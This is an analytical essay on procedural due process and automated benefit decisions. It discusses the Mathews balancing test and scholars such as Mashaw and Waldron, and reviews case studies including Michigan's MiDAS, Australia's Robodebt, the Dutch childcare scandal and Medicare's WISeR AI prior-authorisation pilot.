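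Mashaw argued that people lose self-respect when officials make important decisions about their lives without letting them take part, even if the decisions are correct. The inequality leaves out this loss. One could add a term, V, for the value of being heard, so that the agency should hold a hearing if (p₀ − p₁) × L + V > C. For the AI that is wrong 3 percent of the time, a hearing that halved the errors would pass this test if V were more than $375. But nobody knows how to measure V, and many people would deny that respect should be priced at all. Mashaw also saw that a theory based on dignity is hard to limit, since a claimant could defend almost any extra procedure as more respectful. The Court has given dignity a small role. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), it allowed students suspended without a hearing to recover a nominal dollar even if they had deserved the suspension.

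A procedure based on documents may also be unequal, working well for people whose conditions show up clearly in documents and badly for everyone else. Mashaw suspected that such procedures worked badly for back trouble and for impairments with a psychological side, both of which Eldridge had. Powell's focus on the generality of cases can hide such a difference. Suppose an AI is 99 percent accurate for the six in seven claimants whose conditions a scan can confirm, but only 85 percent accurate for the rest, who have chronic pain. Its overall accuracy would still be 97 percent.

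A court could address much of the equality objection within the Mathews test by applying the test to each group separately. With the same losses and costs as before, a hearing that halved the errors would be worth $1,125 for a claimant with chronic pain and $75 for each of the others. Better statistics would therefore answer part of the equality objection, but not the dignity objection, because data about errors would never show what being heard is worth to someone whose case the agency had already decided correctly.

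Mashaw was also concerned about equal treatment between offices. A court applying the test cannot consider this directly, because it assesses the risk of error for one kind of claimant under one procedure.

### Replacing individual findings with rules

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Court allowed the Social Security Administration to take one question out of the disability hearing. To refuse a claim, the agency often has to show that the claimant could do some other job. Vocational experts used to testify about this in each case, and they could give different answers about similar people. In 1978 the agency replaced much of this testimony with tables that determine the result from a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience.

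The warehouse worker's case shows how the tables worked. She is fifty, and we can suppose that she finished high school and has no skills she could use in an office. The tables classed her as disabled if the judge found that she could do only sedentary work, but not if he found that she could do light work, which involves more standing and lifting. A forty-nine-year-old with the same history would be classed as not disabled even if she could do only sedentary work. The result therefore depended on the worker's age, which was not in dispute, and on what she could physically do, which the judge still had to find out from her and her doctors.

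Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, lost her claim when the agency applied the tables. An appeals court held that the agency should have identified particular jobs she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Campbell was entitled to an individual finding about her abilities, but that the agency could settle once, by rule, what kinds of job exist in the national economy, because those are the same for everyone.

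This decision made treatment more equal, since two claimants with the same capacity and background would no longer get different results because they had different experts. It also narrowed what a claimant could usefully argue. She could still say that the tables didn't fit her, but she could no longer expect the judge to consider evidence about jobs afresh. This made the rest of the hearing more important. Justices Brennan and Thurgood Marshall both wrote separately, concerned that the judge had asked Campbell too little about what work she could manage.

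An agency could cite *Heckler* in defence of software that applies published rules, which software can do reliably. The decision would be harder to extend to an AI model that has learned patterns from old cases. The agency in *Heckler* had adopted its tables through public rulemaking, in which people could read a proposed rule and object to it. People can't do this with a pattern inside a model unless the agency using it finds the pattern and writes it down.

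### Accuracy as a management problem

Before *Mathews*, Mashaw had proposed another way to make decisions accurate. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), he argued that hearings and appeals could not make a mass benefits system fair, because they relied on claimants to find the agency's mistakes. Most claimants lacked the knowledge or confidence to do so. Marcus and colleagues cite a 1965 study of several hundred people refused welfare, only two of whom knew enough about the hearing process to use it.

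Mashaw wanted agencies to look for their own mistakes. Managers would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, check samples of decisions against them, and provide training or extra staff where an office did badly. This can help more people than appeals do. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims and 12 percent of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, and all of them win, appeals correct 1,200 mistakes. Training that lowered the error rate from 12 to 10 percent would prevent 2,000 mistakes, mostly for people who would never have appealed.

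Speed and equal treatment fit easily into this scheme because managers can measure both. Voice is harder to fit in, because good management can benefit a claimant without her knowing about it and without anyone listening to her.

Mashaw developed the point in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), where he described three models of what could make an agency's decisions just. Under "bureaucratic rationality", officials process information and apply the programme's rules as accurately and cheaply as they can. Under "professional treatment", they use their judgment to meet the client's needs, more as doctors or social workers do. Under "moral judgment", they act like a court, hearing competing claims and deciding who deserves what. Under the first model, the warehouse worker would meet an examiner with a file; under the second, a professional who asked what might get her back to work; and under the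 third, a judge who listened to her.

Mashaw thought the disability programme was mainly an example of bureaucratic rationality, and largely defended it as one. An AI that decides claims from files fits that model better than any human office has. But someone who asks only whether the AI is accurate has already chosen one of Mashaw's three models of justice over the others. A claimant who feels that nobody tried to help her, or that nobody listened, may be applying one of the other two, and a lower error rate wouldn't address her complaint.

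Mashaw's scheme also depends on agencies measuring their own errors honestly. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, examined whether the Board of Veterans' Appeals did so. The board decides appeals over disability and other benefits. For more than a decade, its staff lawyers reviewed a random 5 percent of draft decisions and wrote to the judges about any errors, so that the judges could correct them before the decisions went out. Because the selection was random, the researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions fairly. The review made no appreciable difference to how likely veterans were to appeal the board's decisions or to win those appeals.

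The board reported accuracy rates above 90 percent, while the court that hears veterans' appeals reversed or sent back most of the decisions that reached it. Appealed decisions are not typical, but the gap was large enough to be worrying. Ames, who had run the review office, and his coauthors concluded that the programme was designed to produce a good accuracy figure. Reviewers counted only clear errors, and finding more would have made the board look worse. An agency that monitored its own AI would have the same incentive to undercount errors, and its vendor probably would too.

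### Evaluation as a constitutional duty

Ho and Marcus have since drawn different proposals from this work. Ho and colleagues argue that due process already requires agencies to evaluate AI that affects people's benefits. Under the Mathews test, a court has to weigh the risk of a wrongful decision. They argue that an agency that adopts an AI without measuring its errors makes this impossible and exposes claimants to a risk of unknown size.

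Wisconsin's unemployment agency shows how large the uncertainty can be. It used an AI model to decide whether to release held payments. State auditors reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent over the six months of use, although an official said the model "made no mistakes". The agency said it had refused nobody based on the model's output, which limited the harm to claimants. If the model had been stopping benefits at those error rates, a hearing that halved its mistakes would have been worth about $410 a case in the best week and $2,010 in the worst, using the earlier figures, so the agency could not have known whether a $600 hearing was worth holding.

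Courts have not adopted this as a general duty, and Ho and colleagues think litigation is a poor way to establish it. A lawsuit usually concerns one claimant's loss, while one small change to an AI system may affect thousands of people. In the federal case over Michigan's automated fraud accusations, the judges focused more on the wording of notices than on how the state had designed and supervised the system.

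One might object that it is unfair to demand this of AI when agencies rarely evaluate the people it would replace. A strict rule could keep a bad human system in place when an automated one would be better. In a case that involved no AI, Missouri's food assistance office had too few staff to interview applicants, then refused them because they had not been interviewed. A federal court ordered the state to report on its progress in answering calls and offering interviews. Ho and colleagues take the objection seriously. They would match the testing to the stakes, let agencies run small pilots without a full evaluation, and put more weight on monitoring a system in use than on testing it before launch.

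Agencies can test the accuracy of their own answers. Government auditors began testing the Internal Revenue Service's telephone helpline in the 1970s, and the service built its own system of test calls in 1988. In 2023 it reported correct answers to 90.4 percent of tax law questions. When it tried software that guided staff through a caller's problem, early results showed a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. But auditors noticed that the service hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. An agency testing a hybrid procedure could easily make the same mistake.

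Ho and colleagues say that accuracy should be only one of the outcomes an agency evaluates, and they mention dignity, transparency and trust. They leave more room for other values than Powell did. However, their example of another measure is customer satisfaction, and claimants who win tend to be satisfied whether or not anyone listened to them. An agency could correct for that by comparing claimants who got the same result, but the comparison still wouldn't show how many extra days of waiting a better experience is worth.

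### Judges who ask and courts that check

Marcus and colleagues write mainly about state courts, where banks, landlords and debt collectors with lawyers sue people who have none. These defendants already have most of the rights in *Goldberg*, but many can't use them. Marcus and colleagues propose that judges draw out the relevant facts and that courts monitor their own errors. They call this "mediated adversarialism", because the two sides still contest the case but the court helps make it a real contest.

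Their main legal support is *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). A South Carolina court had jailed a father for twelve months for not paying child support, which the law allowed only if he was able to pay. Nobody told him that his ability to pay was what mattered, or asked about his finances, in person or on a form. The judge asked only whether there was "anything you want to say". The Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to give him a lawyer, but that it should have used other safeguards. It suggested telling him that this was the issue, giving him a form about his finances, letting him answer questions about them at the hearing, and expressly finding that he could pay.

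The father had a chance to be heard, but he had no way of knowing what would be useful to say. Claimants for benefits are often in the same position. A tenant may tell a judge about the damp in her flat but not mention that she complained to the landlord, because she doesn't know that her defence depends on it. An active judge would ask whether she had complained, where a passive one would rule against her. Judge Henry Friendly had proposed something similar for mass adjudication in 1975, because he thought officials who investigated for themselves might protect claimants better than a miniature trial would.

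The case for active judging is stronger in benefits agencies than in the courts Marcus and colleagues have in mind. Mashaw argued in 1974 that a court exists to settle a dispute, and has arguably done its job even if one side forgets a good defence. A benefits agency, however, is there to pay the people Congress meant it to pay, so it has made a mistake if a disabled claimant presents her case badly and loses.

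One obstacle is that judges with crowded dockets don't have time to investigate every case, and under pressure they may guess which people deserve more questions. Another is neutrality, since a judge who points out a winning defence has in effect advised one side. This is less of a problem at a disability hearing, where no lawyer appears for the agency, than in an unemployment case, where an employer may be present.

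Court monitoring is meant to reduce the burden on judges. The Los Angeles court receives about 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the defendant never responded. Staff lawyers check them for the documents that state law requires, but have only minutes for each. Even after these checks, more than 10 percent of the judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or materially reduced the amount. The court has been introducing an AI tool to do the same check, and Marcus and colleagues expect it to cost almost nothing per case if it works as well as early tests suggest.

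That would change the other side of the inequality. If an automatic check costs $1 and a wrongful judgment costs the defendant $1,000, the check is worth making if it prevents one error in every thousand cases. Marcus and colleagues argue that the Constitution would then require the check, at least where state law already tells judges to examine the documents. Under the Mathews test, AI can therefore weaken the case for a costly hearing by making accurate first decisions, or strengthen the case for checking decisions by making the checks cheap.

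Of these proposals, the one by Marcus and colleagues leaves the most room for voice. They would keep a hearing where people can tell their own story to a neutral decision-maker, and they warn that management tends to replace this encounter with forms and statistics. A form that asks for the relevant facts may improve accuracy and still stop people from saying what matters to them. But they defend the hearing on grounds of dignity and self-determination, which are not among Powell's three factors. A court that applied only those factors could order every inexpensive check that Marcus and colleagues recommend and still let an agency with a sufficiently accurate AI postpone the hearing or conduct it on paper.

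## What automated benefits systems did to claimants

Some agencies have decided against people without listening to them first, and the decisions lacked the accuracy that might have excused this. The best-known cases come from Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. A pilot programme in US Medicare uses newer technology but has some of the same problems. Missouri's food assistance office harmed applicants in similar ways, even though people did the work.

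### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had collected benefits they weren't entitled to. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' and flagged mismatches. For almost two years, the agency also let it decide that claimants had committed fraud, add a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, and start collection, often with no employee looking at the case.

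Many mismatches had innocent causes. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March might appear to have done both at once. Fraud also requires intent, which the agency tried to establish with a multiple-choice questionnaire. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the agency treated that as proof of intent.

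Some claimants never saw the messages Michigan's unemployment agency sent them. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013, and the agency ruled against him in July 2014. It had written to an online account he no longer used because his benefits had ended. His debt grew to more than $8,000 with penalties and interest. He appealed in April 2015, and the agency took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as too late, then cleared him in November. State auditors said in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it accused people of fraud, according to the local television station FOX 17 (2016).

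Even claimants who responded in time could not always stop the process. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested promptly. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. The agency reviewed the information he had sent only after that, and found that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing. It cancelled the debt in September 2015, three weeks after he sued.

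Published error rates differ, mainly because the state reviewed its cases in stages:

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Ho and colleagues write that the state accused nearly 40,000 people with an error rate of 93 percent. They seem to have combined the count from the full review with the error rate from the first review. The full review's figures imply about 34,000 wrong findings in the computer-only cases and 10,000 in the others.

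The error rate was about half as high when a person had some involvement, but that involvement may not explain the whole difference. The agency didn't assign cases at random, and claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to reach an employee. Even then, the error rate was 44 percent, which is far too high for findings of fraud. Employees started from an accusation made by the software, so automation bias may explain some of their mistakes.

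After the first review, Representative Sander Levin called on the state to recheck every automated case, Michigan Public (2016) reported. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could recover damages if they proved that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. The state settled a class action for $20 million that autumn, according to Bridge Michigan.

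### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia made a similar mistake with far more people. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its welfare department used annual income figures from the tax office to recalculate benefits it had already paid. The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The tax figures didn't show these, so the software spread the income evenly, often over all 26 fortnights of the year.

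Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. She earned A$26,000 in all, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. Judged by that average, she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and the department would want much of the benefit back. Averaging does little harm to someone with a steady wage, but people who need unemployment benefits seldom have one.

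Before Robodebt, an official who saw a mismatch would usually ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, the department treated the average as her real income. This reversed the burden of proof, since a government normally has to show that someone owes it money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in 2017 that the first letters didn't include the phone number of the team handling the reviews.

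Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the scheme's use of averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

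According to the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and pay another A$112 million, including legal costs. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. In 2023 it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing the agreed compensation to A$587 million.

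### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An algorithm contributed to the Dutch scandal and is often blamed for it, but a harsh reading of the law probably caused more of the harm.

Dutch parents received a childcare allowance in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority, which ran the programme, held that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing for that year. If she had received €10,000 and was €500 short on her own share, she could have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted this interpretation for years.

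From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for concluding that the score was wrong. The software only selected applications for checking and did not calculate what anyone owed. Officials also selected some families without it. In one case, they stopped payments to more than 200 families after fraud investigators suspected the families' childcare agency in Eindhoven.

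The authority asked many of these parents for more documents without saying which ones were missing. Some who later requested their files received many pages that officials had blacked out. Parents could object and then go to court, but the judges applied the same all-or-nothing rule. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it considered grossly negligent or dishonest.

In October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation of the law and ruled that the authority could reduce a repayment in proportion to the shortfall. A parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, with standard compensation of €30,000 each.

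### AI and prior approval in Medicare

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled, has traditionally paid for most treatments without advance approval. A pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) changed this in January 2026 for 13 kinds of treatment in six states. In those states, a doctor who wants to give a steroid injection for back pain must either request approval first or treat the patient and risk not being paid. Six technology companies check the patient's records against Medicare's existing coverage rules with the help of AI.

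The government had reason to look harder at these treatments. Spending on skin substitutes for wounds rose nearly 700 percent in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Abe Sutton, the official in charge, says WISeR aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

The way WISeR pays its vendors is harder to defend. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare's regular contractors recover the cost of their reviews, while WISeR vendors receive a share of the spending they avert. As safeguards, a clinician must review every refusal, and a vendor earns nothing from a refusal if the patient wins an appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce a vendor's pay, but only by 5 to 10 percent,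 according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. A vendor that normally earned $100 for each refusal that stands would earn $90 after the largest cut, and could make up the loss if 11 percent more refusals stood.

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* explains that a vendor is paid only after it has dealt with every resubmission. The vendor therefore gains nothing from refusing a request if the doctor contests the refusal and wins, but it profits from a wrongful refusal if the doctor and patient give up.

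Doctors have reported refusals that did not match their notes or requests. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the procedure because of numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details, though a hurried human could make the same mistakes. The head of Oklahoma's vendor told KFF Health News that he had heard of no such AI errors and that 88 percent of requests with adequate clinical support get immediate approval.

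EFF found that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. It is unclear from these numbers how many refusals were wrong, because the government chose the treatments partly on the grounds that doctors overused them.

Doctors and patients often heard nothing useful. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sent warnings to four of the six vendors between January and March. New Jersey's vendor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's vendor had sent no letters. Virtix, which covers Washington state, had sent some letters that were blank or incomplete. New Jersey's vendor accepted responsibility, while Arizona's blamed a rushed start and said its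 clinical reviews had not suffered.

In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Its online portal still wasn't working in early February, and doctors complained of waiting weeks for approvals that were supposed to be automatic.

CMS told lawmakers that vendors took between one day and about three to decide. A letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) objects that this seems to count only the vendor's part of the wait. A Senate Finance Committee (2026) background paper also alleges that vendors often meet the deadline by first refusing the request, which forces the doctor to apply again. Hospitals in Washington state reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight, according to the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme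 Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, had been unable to leave the house. His vendor refused him once, and he received approval more than seven weeks after he first applied.

WISeR reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the pilot states with others over the first six months. Use of steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and use of the remaining targeted treatments fell by about 20 percent. Use of treatments that officials had considered including but left out did not change significantly. The effect faded in the second quarter. The researchers couldn't tell whether the patients who went without treatment would have benefited from it.

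The government maintains that WISeR does not change the coverage rules. GAO replied that a change in procedure can affect who gets paid even if the criteria stay the same, and concluded in May 2026 that the government should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding, but the bill stalled. Hanson reports that the pilot was still running in November, under temporary funding that expires on December 11.

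### Missouri's missing interviews

Federal rules generally require a state to interview people before giving them food assistance, so in principle Missouri's applicants had more chance to be heard than the people Michigan accused of fraud. But Missouri conducted most interviews through its understaffed call centre, where callers waited for hours or were cut off because the queue was full. If 30 days passed without an interview, the state refused the application without assessing whether the applicant was poor enough to qualify.

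Refusal letters gave the missed interview as the reason, as if applicants had chosen to skip it. Around half of Missouri's refusals were for missed interviews. Applicants could appeal or apply again, but a new application sent them back to the same phone line. Mary Holmes, a seriously ill woman in St. Louis, sued with others in 2022. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled in May 2024 that the state had violated food assistance law, disability law and due process.

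Understaffed offices have failed claimants elsewhere too. Ho and colleagues report that state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims during the pandemic, and that for much of 2020 more than a third of applicants waited over a month for benefits.

### Suppose each system had been accurate

If every final decision in these five cases had been correct, most of the harm in Michigan and Australia would not have occurred, because hardly anyone would have faced a demand for money they didn't owe. A claimant would often be sensible to choose a correct decision with no hearing or explanation over a wrong decision after a patient hearing.

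Australia could have had such a system, because employers held the fortnightly pay records and officials already knew how to ask for them. It would have been much harder in Michigan. Wage records can show that a claimant's report was false, but not whether she lied, misread the form or relied on something her employer told her, so an accurate finding of fraud usually depends on hearing her explanation.

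Accuracy would have helped Dutch parents much less. Until October 2019, the courts read the law as requiring a demand for €10,000 over a €500 shortfall. Better software would have applied that reading to more families, faster. A sympathetic official who believed he had no discretion might not have helped either, although enough conversations between parents and officials might have led someone to question the rule. The complaint about citizenship would also remain, because even if non-citizens made more mistakes on average, the model would still have singled out careful non-citizens because of other people's mistakes.

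In the Medicare pilot, the remaining harm would be delay. Edgerly's final decision was right, so it would count as a success in any measure of accuracy. If 1,000 patients received the right answer after seven weeks instead of two, accuracy would be 100 percent, but they would have waited a combined 5,000 extra weeks. Better software could reduce this delay if the agency also made sure the answers arrived.

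Missouri's interview requirement is the hardest case for anyone who wants to guarantee claimants a conversation with an official. It shut out people who would have received food aid if an AI had decided correctly from their pay records and bank statements. The state could still have offered an interview to anyone it was about to refuse, but requiring one for every grant did more harm than deciding on paper would have done.

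The older cases are weak evidence of how accurate current AI is, because MiDAS and Robodebt mostly applied fixed rules that a clerk could have followed with a calculator. WISeR's vendors use newer technology, but nobody has published their error rates. Scandals are also a biased sample, since governments don't hold inquiries into systems that pay people correctly and on time.

These cases are better evidence of how agencies behave when they don't have to listen to claimants. Bauserman told the Michigan agency that it was wrong, and it took his tax refund before checking. The Australian department kept using averaging for more than two years after Carney told it that the method couldn't prove a debt. Lawsuits over software that cut home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho also arose partly because recipients couldn't find out how the state had reached its numbers. An accurate system can become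 inaccurate when a rule or data source changes, and an agency that ignores complaints will be slow to notice.

So far, listening has seemed valuable mainly as a way to catch mistakes. But some of the people Michigan accused had lied. Suppose one of them first learned of the finding when the state took her tax refund. She owed the money, and a hearing might not have reduced the debt at all. She could still object that the agency had labeled her a fraud without ever putting the accusation to her, and many people would find that objection reasonable.

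## The argument that a hearing has value apart from its result

The Michigan claimant who really had lied would have lost at any honest hearing. The agency took only money that she owed, so anyone who thinks it wronged her has to object to something other than the result. In *Evaluating and Improving Legal Processes* (1974), the legal philosopher Robert Summers argued that people can evaluate a legal process as well as its results. He used the term "process values" for the qualities that make a process good in itself.

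Several American scholars went on to defend hearings along these lines. Their arguments differ in detail, but a common version has four steps:

1. When an agency decides a claim, it judges a person's conduct or need.
2. Anyone who judges a person should treat her as someone who can answer for herself.
3. A hearing treats her that way, because she can speak to the decider before the decision.
4. An agency that skips the hearing therefore wrongs her, even if it decides correctly.

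### Why judging someone might mean hearing her

If the agency refuses the warehouse worker's claim, it implies that she can do more than she says, and if it accuses her of fraud, it says that she lied. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, contrasts such decisions with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. An inspector can learn all he needs by looking at the house, but a claimant has her own view of what happened. Waldron thinks the law should respect people as "beings capable of explaining themselves". Lord Reed quoted the passage in the UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013).

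This description fits some decisions poorly. For example, an agency makes almost no judgment about a worker when it refuses her unemployment benefits because she earned $200 too little last year.

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, explained why respect might require a chance to answer. To be a person rather than a thing, he wrote, is "at least to be consulted about what is done with one". Frank Michelman, in *Formal and Associational Aims in Procedural Due Process* (1977), separated two reasons for wanting a hearing. A person may want to enforce something the law already gives her. She may also want the official to explain himself and let her take part, even if the law gives her nothing. A tenant whose lease has run out may have no right to stay but may still think the housing authority should talk to her before evicting her.

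Mashaw tried to turn this idea into a full theory in the 1980s, but he also distrusted it. He warned that people are so used to presenting their wish for a better result as a complaint about fairness that they may no longer be able to tell the two apart.

In his Tanner Lectures, Waldron (2009) argues that law has its own idea of dignity, a high standing that once belonged to people of rank and now belongs to everyone. He advises against treating dignity as a moral idea first and a legal one second. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he adds that people usually defend even the formal side of the rule of law, such as clear and public rules, by appealing to dignity and liberty. Dignity may sound too vague to support a legal right, but on this view the right to answer an accusation is part of a legal status that people already have, so nobody has to derive it from a theory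 of respect.

A claimant who writes a letter to an official has also answered for herself, if the official reads it, so none of this shows that the answer must be spoken. Lord Bingham, a British judge, pointed out in an earlier parole case that it is hard to make a good argument without knowing what is troubling the decision-maker. The case for a live exchange depends on this point, though officials could partly meet the need by writing to the claimant with their doubts and reading her reply.

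### A decider that never errs

In *Procedural Justice*, Solum (2004) separates respect from accuracy by imagining a secret criminal court that always reaches the right verdict. The court keeps the defendant out and accepts nothing from him in writing. Solum calls it Star Chamber, after the old English court, and thinks it would treat even guilty defendants unfairly. He thinks making the defendant sit through his trial in silence would in some ways be worse.

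At a benefits agency, a decider like that would have every relevant fact, including how the warehouse worker spends her afternoons, and everyone would know that it never makes a mistake.

A claimant whom the agency pays in full has little to complain about. She stated her need on the application and the agency accepted it, so in a sense it has already heard her. Solum might object. He argues that a professor whose colleagues shut her out of a faculty meeting has a complaint even if she likes their decision and enjoyed the free time. But the professor belongs to the faculty and has a share in running it, whereas a claimant has no such role in a benefits office.

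The claimant could have a better complaint about the grounds for the decision. Suppose she applied because of a back problem and the decider grants the claim because of depression. The finding is true and the money is the same, but an official record now lists depression, which she never had a chance to discuss.

The grounds for a decision matter even more when the decider rightly refuses a claim. If the claimant's past earnings were too low, a hearing could do little except repeat the calculation to her. But a finding that she could work despite her pain contradicts her account of her own body. She may sincerely believe that she can't work, and be mistaken. An official could tell her this and listen to her reply, whereas a letter might leave her wondering whether the agency thinks she was faking.

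A claimant rightly accused of fraud has the strongest case for a hearing, even though she deserves the finding. The agency is blaming her, and people who blame someone normally owe her a chance to respond. She can confess, explain that she was behind on the rent, apologise or ask for time to pay. The decider may know in advance how she would respond, but knowing that she would apologise isn't the same as receiving her apology. If the law allows a confession or an apology to reduce the penalty, what she says at the hearing can change the correct penalty even if it reveals no mistake.

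A decider can be free of error only where the law has a right answer. If the law allows either answer on whether a pay cut is good cause for quitting, someone has to choose. The worker's arguments could then help shape that choice, however much the decider already knows about her.

### Two pupils and three prisoners

Courts have had to decide what a hearing is worth to people who might have lost anyway. *Carey v. Piphus*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1978, concerned two Chicago pupils who were each suspended for 20 days without a proper hearing. A principal saw Jarius Piphus, a high school freshman, pass an irregularly shaped cigarette to another student and thought he smelled marijuana. Piphus denied it. Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, wore an earring, which his principal had banned as a sign of gang membership. Brisco said it was a symbol of black pride and refused to take it off.

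The Supreme Court had to decide what the pupils should receive if their suspensions were justified, which no court had found. A lower court had said they should receive substantial damages even then, because the lack of a hearing was an injury in itself. The pupils argued that due process also guarantees a "feeling of just treatment", and that courts should presume distress whenever officials deny due process.

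Justice Powell, who had also written *Mathews*, disagreed. He wrote that the rules of due process protect people against mistaken or unjustified losses, not against losses as such. The pupils could recover damages for distress only if they proved that the lack of a hearing had caused it. Some people feel no distress about faulty procedure, some learn of the fault only when they consult a lawyer, and others may be upset about the suspension itself. But Powell also called the right to due process "absolute", meaning that it doesn't depend on whether the person would have won. So if the suspensions were justified, each pupil should still receive up to one dollar.

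The dollar in damages weakly supports the fourth step of the argument. The Court accepted that officials violate a right when they punish a pupil correctly but without a hearing, yet it declined to put any real value on that right. Brisco's case better supports the view that the right is worth more. He wore the earring openly, so no one disputed what he had done. He and the principal disagreed about what the earring meant, and at a hearing he could have argued his view to an official who had not yet decided to suspend him.

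In *Osborn*, the Parole Board, which decides whether certain prisoners can safely be released, had refused oral hearings to three prisoners, including Michael Osborn and James Reilly. Osborn was released under supervision in February 2009 and recalled to custody the same day, after reaching his hostel 20 minutes late. He disputed much of the official account, including a remark about firearms. The board considered 12,388 such recalls in 2009–10 and sent 145 to a hearing. Under its guidance, prisoners with no fixed release date could not have a hearing if they had no realistic prospect of release or a move to an open prison.

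The court ruled unanimously that all three men should have had a hearing. Lord Reed wrote that a prisoner need not show that he is likely to win, because he may need the hearing to show it. That reason is about accuracy, but Lord Reed also named two other purposes. The first is respect for people whose rights are at stake, who should be able to take part if they have something relevant to say. He illustrated this with an old judicial remark that God heard Adam's defence before passing sentence, although God already knew everything Adam could tell him. The second is the rule of law, since officials who listen are more likely to act as the law requires.

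The purpose Lord Reed calls the rule of law looks much like accuracy. He also mentions research on the anger and despair of prisoners who think the board unfair, and the possible effects on their rehabilitation. Those are results too, though not of the decision itself. If the board never made a mistake and prisoners took their refusals calmly, respect would be the only one of his reasons for a hearing that remained. Lord Reed limits that respect to people with something relevant to say, though the story of Adam suggests that what they say doesn't have to be new to the decider.

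The ruling changed practice. The Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) accepts that a dispute of fact may now require a hearing even if resolving it would not materially affect the outcome. A High Court judge described *Osborn* as "now well-settled" in *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board*. Reilly had his hearing in 2011, while the litigation continued, and was not released. Like the American pupils, he received no substantial damages. But the UK Supreme Court required hearings before refusals become final, which gives a prisoner more than a dollar in damages afterwards would.

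### Whether procedure only guards against mistakes

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argues in *Are Procedural Rights Derivative Substantive Rights?* (1998) that people have a right not to bear too high a risk of losing what is rightfully theirs, but no right to procedures as such. Suppose a hearing cuts the chance of a wrongful fraud finding from 4 percent to 1 percent. On Alexander's view, the claimant's right to the hearing is really a right to that lower risk. An AI that achieved 1 percent without a hearing would protect her equally well, and if the AI never erred, she would have no claim to any further procedure.

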